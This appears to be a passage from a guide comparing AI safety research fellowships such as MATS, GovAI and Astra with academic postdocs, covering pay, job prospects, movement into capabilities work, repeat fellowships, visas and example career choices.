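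The modellers compared programmes with paying a talented scientist for one year, or a PhD student for five, to research trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Professional programmes did well against these alternatives, but the modellers called their results tentative. The comparison also depends on how much more a scientist's year counts than a student's. A reader who searched the code found every ability setting equal to one and couldn't see where a tenfold difference between scientists and students came from.

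None of the modelled programmes is a mentored fellowship like MATS or ERA. Undergraduate stipends are probably the closest, but they pay much younger people for a different kind of work. The models are more useful as a template, since anyone using them has to write down each assumption.

### Do fellowships train people for capabilities work?

A fellow who learns to train and test language models can use the same skills to make them more powerful, which is known as capabilities work. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was working or interning on capabilities. That share is small, but the true one may be higher, because more than half of all alumni didn't answer and those who had gone into capabilities might be the least willing to tell MATS.

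Defenders of MATS also argue that each additional person matters more in safety because it is the smaller field. One illustration, with invented numbers, starts with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If 1,000 MATS alumni split evenly between the two groups, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

This argument is too permissive. With those starting numbers, the ratio improves whenever more than one alumnus in eleven goes into safety, so even a programme that sent 90% of its alumni into capabilities and the rest into safety would improve it. Whether that programme did good overall would depend on how much the extra capabilities researchers sped up dangerous systems, which the ratio doesn't measure. A better defence is that few alumni seem to work on capabilities, and some of those who do would have done so anyway.

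Jobs at AI companies make the question harder to settle. Most programmes count an alumnus on a safety team at Anthropic as a success, but someone who objects to the company's race to build stronger models may see the same job as adding to the problem. Programmes could at least separate safety jobs from other jobs at these companies when they publish their figures. MATS has said that rapid growth of the field carries risks if powerful AI is still far away, and in 2023 it defended its own growth partly on the grounds that it expected powerful AI fairly soon.

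### Are there enough jobs and mentors?

Over 20 research fellowships were on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, according to Kairos and Constellation, which both run talent programmes. They wrote in April that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for programme managers, operations staff and other generalists often have five or fewer among hundreds of applicants. They also think the field now gains less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10%.

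The few available figures on vacancies suggest a shortage of junior posts. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on June 17. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Among the 11 roles that stated a minimum level of experience, the median was four years. If each of the four junior roles stayed open for a month, the eight organisations would advertise about 50 a year. Many jobs are never advertised, and these organisations are a small part of the field, but 50 is still far below 2,000.

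Interviews that MATS held in late 2025 help explain this. MATS found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise newcomers, even where they had money to hire, so they looked for researchers who could work without much help and judged candidates by having worked with them or by the opinion of a trusted colleague.

MATS replies that fellowships provide this evidence, because a mentor watches someone work for months and can then recommend them. Employers also save time if a programme has already screened thousands of applicants, which is a benefit even when the fellow would have found a job anyway. But MATS has an interest in this conclusion, and some of its interviewees complained that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who needs close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, so that they could assess four or five times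 as many people.

Fellows can also create jobs by founding organisations, as about a tenth of MATS alumni have done. But new organisations need experienced staff, so they may add to the shortage of mentors in their first years.

Kairos and Constellation responded by starting the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists in summer 2026. They hoped to find jobs for most of the residents who wanted one within 12 months of the programme's end, so they can't yet know whether it worked. They also had a reason to emphasise the shortage, because they were advertising the programme. Still, the advice to consider work other than research is sound for a fellow who enjoys managing projects more than running experiments.

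AI may reduce the number of junior research jobs further. The organisations MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. In their experience, senior engineers notice badly designed code written by AI, while junior engineers often accept it and produce software that someone has to rewrite.

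Most of the technical organisations expected people who can invent new research directions to become more valuable within two years. These were forecasts from 23 conversations, and MATS hadn't formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was. They still give fellows a reason to practise choosing and judging experiments, because AI tools may replace routine coding sooner than those skills.

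### Do people move from one fellowship to the next?

In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship. The table shows how many had done another fellowship before or after, for programmes covered in earlier sections and for all nine combined.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
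| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay considers it inefficient that more than 10% of people do another fellowship after one that should lead directly to a job. The true share is probably higher, because the data include people who were still in their fellowship and couldn't yet have started another, and because fellows are less likely to list a minor programme on LinkedIn.

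One reader found that about 10% of each MATS cohort were returning MATS fellows, and compared them to students who do several internships before they graduate. The comparison works well for someone who goes from a part-time project at SPAR to full-time research at MATS. The two most common links in the data are between SPAR and MATS and between ERA and GovAI, with 13 people each. Someone who moves between ERA and GovAI may gain a better-known affiliation and a new supervisor, but has to settle into another short project.

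Another reader wondered how many people do a second fellowship mainly for the money and would do better with a grant. Clay's data can't show this, because a LinkedIn profile doesn't record whether someone wanted a second fellowship or took it after failing to find a job. Programmes could ask former fellows who apply again why they are applying, and direct those who need only funding to a grant-maker.

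## How does a fellowship compare with an academic postdoc?

A three-month fellowship is closer to an internship than to a postdoc. The closest alternative to a postdoc is a visiting post of one or two years, which usually pays much more and often doesn't require a doctorate. A postdoc is probably still the safer choice for someone who wants to become a professor.

### What counts as a postdoc

In January 2007, two of the main US research funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, agreed to define a postdoc as someone with a doctorate or equivalent degree who is doing a temporary, defined period of advanced training under a mentor (NIH and NSF, 2007). The training should give them the skills and research independence they need for their chosen career. Apart from requiring a doctorate, this definition fits many AI safety fellowships quite well.

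Funders and universities limit the length of a postdoc in different ways. According to the NSF criteria on the University of Texas at San Antonio's *Research Staff* page, a postdoc should generally have earned the doctorate within the last five to seven years and hold a post that lasts no longer than that. New York University's general policy is that no one should remain a postdoc more than five years after the PhD. NIH supports postdocs on its national training awards for up to three years.

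A single fellowship appointment is shorter than a postdoc appointment. The University of California's union contract (2026) sets a two-year minimum for a first postdoc appointment, but the university can end it at the first anniversary with 30 days' notice. A new postdoc there can therefore count on only about a year, the same as a Research Scholar at GovAI, though the appointment normally continues for a second year.

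The National Academies argue in *The Disconnect Between the Ideal and Reality* that postdoc positions too often fall short of their definition as a temporary period of mentored training. An applicant comparing a professor with a fellowship mentor can ask each how often they met with the last few people they supervised.

### The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute has funded university postdocs in AI safety. Its Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship pays $80,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, according to the institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. Fellows also get a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing.

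According to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute* listing, applicants had to find a mentor at the host institution, typically a professor, who would commit in writing to supporting their research. The programme appears to have been small, as the institute lists four postdoctoral fellows from 2022 to 2024. Their hosts included Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

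The Future of Life Institute has paused the programme while it reconsiders its direction. The last deadline was January 5, 2026. The institute isn't accepting applications this autumn and has given no date for a new round.

Unusually, fellows also had to pledge to donate half of their gross pay to charity, including half of any bonuses and stock options, if they joined certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build human-level or more capable AI and aren't pushing for strong, binding regulation, and the institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them. The institute believes that people who join such a company harm humanity, even if they work on its safety team. The pledge doesn't say when the donations would end, so anyone offered a future fellowship on these terms should ask.

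While the programme is paused, someone who wants a university postdoc in AI safety has to find a professor with money for the post or bring funding from elsewhere.

### What the posts pay over a year

NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026) sets the pay for postdocs on its training awards at $63,480 a year for people with no postdoctoral experience, rising to $77,076 after seven years. The awards fund health research, so few AI safety researchers will be on this scale, but it is a useful official benchmark.

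Universities in California pay somewhat more. The University of California (2026) raised its scale by 3.5% on October 1, bringing the minimum for a new postdoc to $71,491, according to UCSF's *Pay and Benefits* page. Caltech's minimum rose to $75,268 the same day, according to its *Exempt Salary Threshold and Postdoc Minimum Salary Summary 2026* (2026).

The University of Oxford employs many postdocs on Research Grade 7. An advert from August, *Postdoctoral Researcher in Biological Mass Spectrometry* (2026), offers £39,424 to £47,779. The university's *Main Salary and grading structure with effect from 1 April 2026* (2026) shows that these figures include a local supplement of £1,730. The university's *Pay awards* page announces a 2% rise in basic salary, backdated to August 1, and no change to the supplement, so the range is now about £40,200 to £48,700. Basic pay should be similar at many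 other UK universities because it comes from a national scale. The employers' association, UCEA, lists 138 institutions as taking part in this year's negotiations in *2026-27 New JNCHES pay round* (2026).

The table puts these posts and the fellowships on a yearly basis.

| Post | Yearly rate | What one appointment pays |
|---|---|---|
| MATS short fellowship, winter 2027 | $76,800 ($6,400 a month) | About $17,700 to $19,200 over 12 weeks, plus housing |
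| Astra Fellowship | $100,800 ($8,400 a month) | $42,000 over five months |
| University of California postdoc, minimum | $71,491 | At least $142,982 over two years, unless released after one |
| Buterin postdoc, now paused | $80,000 | Depends on the length of the award |
| Oxford postdoc, Research Grade 7 | About £40,200 to £48,700 | Depends on the contract |
| GovAI Research Scholar | Typically at least £75,000 in London or $100,000 in Washington | The same, over 12 months |
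| MATS Residency | $155,000 to $285,000 | $77,500 to $570,000 over 6 to 24 months |

The yearly rates for MATS and Astra are misleading on their own because no fellow receives them for a full year. A University of California postdoc on the minimum salary earns about $5,960 a month. If an Astra fellow found no other paid work after the programme, the postdoc's total earnings would overtake the fellow's about two months after it ended. For a MATS fellow paid $19,200, this would take about two weeks.

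An extension reduces this risk. A MATS fellow who continues for six months would receive about $65,300 in a little over nine months, more than a new postdoc on the NIH scale gets in a year. They could go about seven weeks without pay before falling behind the California postdoc. Most MATS fellows get an extension, but they can't be sure of one when they give up a job or turn down a postdoc.

MATS also provides free housing, while a postdoc has to pay rent out of salary. If a room in Berkeley costs $1,500 a month, free housing raises the yearly rate at MATS from $76,800 to $94,800, which is close to Astra's rate.

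The longer visiting posts pay more than a postdoc even without these adjustments. The minimum salary in the MATS Residency is more than twice the University of California's minimum, and the lowest typical salary for a GovAI scholar in London is over 50% higher than the top of Oxford's ordinary range. Oxford contributes a larger share of salary to pensions, 14.5% compared with 10% at GovAI, but GovAI's contribution is larger in pounds. The University of Oxford's *Salary Scales* for 2024–25 shows a contribution of £5,608 on a salary of £38,674, while 10% of a £75,000 GovAI salary is £7,500.

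### How the work differs

| | Short fellowship | Visiting post | University postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | No doctorate needed at most programmes | No doctorate needed at MATS or GovAI, but applicants need a record of good work | Doctorate, usually recent |
| Length | About 9 weeks to 5 months, before any extension | 6 to 24 months | Often one to two years at first, with a limit of about five at some universities |
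| Supervision | Mentor, usually every week | From weekly meetings at GovAI to a review about every 12 weeks at MATS | A senior academic |
| Topic | Often a project the mentor proposes | Mostly the researcher's choice | Depends on who won the funding |
| Compute | Up to $16,000 a month at MATS | No preset cap in the MATS Residency | Depends on the grant and the university |
| Teaching | None | Not among the listed duties at MATS or GovAI | Varies |
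| Peer review | Sometimes, often after the programme ends | Optional | Usual for academic papers |

A fellow in a three-month programme often joins a mentor's project, learns how an experienced researcher works and leaves with a reference, much as an intern would. A doctoral student can do this over a summer without giving up the degree. Someone deciding between a postdoc and a short fellowship can often do both, one after the other.

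The choice of topic depends largely on who funds the work. Oxford's mass spectrometry postdoc will work under two professors on a grant from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, so the subject was fixed before anyone applied. A Buterin fellow brings their own project, but it has to fit the Future of Life Institute's definition of research on AI and existential risk. Preventing collisions between self-driving cars, for example, wouldn't normally qualify.

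MATS also has preferred research areas, which are keeping AI-assisted research checkable, evaluations and technical governance, and the safety of AI systems that act on their own or with each other. It says this list isn't meant to limit what residents propose. An applicant with a theoretical project outside these areas can email MATS before applying to ask whether it would be considered.

For researchers who train large models, compute is an important part of the comparison. The $10,000 Buterin fund has to cover travel as well as computing, and a technical fellow at MATS could spend that much on compute in two and a half weeks. Some universities have their own computing clusters, so a postdoc may have access to more compute than the fund can buy. A governance researcher may never need more than a laptop and a model subscription.

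Peer review takes longer than a short programme allows. GovAI accepts policy memos, reports and blog posts as well as academic papers from its scholars, and MATS reviews residents' work through its own panel. These are reasonable ways to judge research that officials or engineers need quickly. But university hiring committees usually want peer-reviewed papers, so residents who hope to apply for academic jobs will have to plan for them.

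### Employment rights and visas

Two postdocs with the same job title can have different rights. NYU's postdoctoral associates are employees as well as trainees and are entitled to mentored career development. NIH fellows receive a stipend, and NIH gives most host institutions another $12,400 per fellow for costs including health insurance. Anyone with an offer should ask whether they would be an employee and who would pay for their insurance.

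Most short fellowships pay a stipend, so fellows may have to arrange insurance, tax and pension savings themselves. The one- and two-year posts are more like ordinary jobs. GovAI scholars get health insurance, extended parental leave and 33 days of paid holiday, including public holidays. MATS gives its London residents 20 days of leave plus bank holidays, normally 28 days in all, and its US residents 17 days of paid time off.

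These benefits last only as long as the contract. The University of California states when it can release a new postdoc and how much notice it must give, while a MATS resident would have to ask the program about its terms for ending a contract early.

For a foreign applicant, the choice may depend on visas. Constellation supports J-1 exchange visas for Astra fellows and can take international students on F-1 visas if their university approves the work as practical training. This makes Astra easier to join for someone finishing a US degree than for someone who left university years ago.

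A J-1 visa can also affect the next job, because US law requires some J-1 visitors to spend two years in their home country before they can get certain work visas or permanent residence. Most postdocs and fellows will soon need another job, so fellows may want to check whether this rule applies to them before they accept a place.

### What MATS asks people who could do a postdoc

MATS asks applicants for the Residency's Anchor track to explain why a two-year research post is the right next step for them rather than a PhD, a postdoc or another role. It also asks for evidence that they have taken charge of an open-ended problem and made progress, and for two references from people who have supervised or evaluated their work. It doesn't require peer-reviewed publications.

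It is useful to ask why you would choose the Residency over a university, even if you decide not to apply. A convincing answer might be that the project needs a lot of compute and a mixture of engineering and policy work that no single department would supervise. An economist who wants to teach and publish in economics journals would find it harder to explain why they shouldn't join a university. A higher salary is a good reason to prefer the Residency, but mentioning it won't help MATS much in judging the research.

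All Residency applicants also answer a short question about what they would do if MATS turned them down. Their answers could help measure the programme's counterfactual effect, but they would be weak evidence on their own because applicants have a reason to make their alternatives sound worse than they are. MATS could check a year later what the rejected applicants did, and whether those who planned to do a postdoc got one.

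### The argument over academic training

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan defend the PhD, and only part of their argument supports a postdoc. They think it takes about five years to become a research lead, but a new PhD graduate has already spent most of that time, so this point gives little reason to stay at a university. They also believe that top professors are as good as senior team leads at AI companies. If so, a postdoc with one of these professors could be better training than a year at a research centre where the most senior colleague has only a few years' experience.

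Even Gleave and his co-authors concede that a doctorate usually teaches little about which results matter for safety. So Kidd's case for an apprenticeship with experienced mentors applies to some new PhDs as much as to undergraduates. A visiting post could teach this, because the researcher's colleagues work on safety too. A new PhD who can already judge which results matter, perhaps from time in a department with several safety researchers, has less to gain from moving.

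Kidd co-directs MATS, so he has a stake in the answer. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, so his support for universities is more persuasive than that of a professor recruiting students would be.

The objection that a PhD takes too long applies much less to a postdoc, because the Anchor track can last as long as a postdoc. For someone who thinks only the next year or two matters, the more relevant difference is how soon each post lets them start useful work. A researcher who already has a professor and funding could begin a postdoc before the first MATS residents start in early 2027.

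The Future of Life Institute wants its fellowships to support a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. That aim is a reasonable argument for university posts, since many independent programmes rely on mentors from AI companies. But universities also take money from companies, and an independent centre can refuse it. The pause in the Buterin programme shows that a university post can depend on a single donor, as a place at MATS does.

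A good supervisor matters more than the type of institution. Someone with an offer from a professor who knows the field and meets postdocs every week should usually take it over a visiting post with a distant supervisor, unless the difference in pay is decisive. Without such an offer, a new PhD who wants to work on AI safety has good reason to look outside universities.

### What jobs come next

New PhDs in computing have unusually good alternatives to a postdoc. The median salary for those with a definite job other than a postdoc was $156,000 in 2024, according to *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering. The minimum salary in the MATS Residency is about the same, while a new University of California postdoc on the minimum salary earns less than half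 as much. NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector* reports that in every broad field, new PhDs going into postdocs expected lower pay than those going into industry.

A postdoc isn't always necessary for an academic career in computing. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* shows that, of the 2024 graduates who went straight into a job, 67.1% went into industry and 26.9% into universities. Among the university group, 58.8% had tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship. That is about 16% of all those who went straight into a job (0.269 × 0.588).

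NCSES reports that the share of computing PhDs with definite plans for a postdoc rose by 6 to 8 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, among the largest increases in any field. Some may have wanted more training, while others may have found fewer good jobs in industry, where the share of new PhDs taking jobs fell.

These figures describe people's first step after the PhD, so they can't show how many postdocs eventually become professors. Fellowships' placement figures don't show how many fellows do either, because they mostly count anyone working in AI safety, whether at a university, a company or a non-profit. Programmes could help would-be academics by reporting how many alumni with doctorates applied for university jobs and how many got one.

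### Three people choosing between the routes

Someone who will finish a machine learning PhD in spring 2027 and wants to be a professor should apply for tenure-track jobs straight away, since some of their classmates will get one. They should also look for a postdoc with a professor who works on safety. A summer fellowship before the new job starts would let them meet mentors from outside their university with little harm to their academic career.

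This graduate might also consider the MATS Residency. Over two years, its minimum salary would pay about $167,000 more than the University of California's minimum. But the Residency has no academic track record yet, and time spent there could count against them later. At NYU, where the usual limit is five years from the PhD, two years at MATS would probably leave only three for a postdoc. MATS would be a good choice only if they can publish peer-reviewed papers there and keep in touch with professors who will recommend them. For a legal scholar, LawAI's two-year Academic Fellowship would be a better fit, because it is for people who plan to apply to US law schools.

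An experienced software engineer without a doctorate can't take a postdoc and would have to start with a PhD. The standard NIH stipend for doctoral students is $29,364 a year, although computing departments may pay more. An Astra fellow gets $42,000 in five months. For an engineer who isn't sure about research, a programme like Astra is a much cheaper way to try it than a PhD, even after allowing for the salary they would give up.

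If this engineer has already led an open-ended project, they could apply for the Residency now, and a manager could vouch for any confidential work. If they have only built what other people specified, they would do better to spend the winter on a small independent study and apply when the next window opens in March 2027. A PhD would make sense later if they wanted to choose research questions and supervise others, and knew a professor who could teach them how.

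Suppose a policy researcher from India with a master's degree wants to work on US AI policy. They can't do a postdoc without a doctorate, but they could apply to GovAI. GovAI prefers people who focus on US federal policy to be in Washington, and it can support a US visa only in exceptional cases. The researcher would have a much better chance of a visa for its London office, with a project on international competition or on how AI companies manage risk. GovAI is also open to people who live elsewhere, so working from India may be possible.

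A researcher who has to be in Washington could apply to the MATS Residency, which has an office there and offers visa support, but they would need a substantial body of policy work to get in. Astra would bring them to Berkeley for five months, far from Congress, and they would face another visa problem when it ended. For someone early in their career, the most realistic plan is probably to spend a year in London and then try again for Washington.
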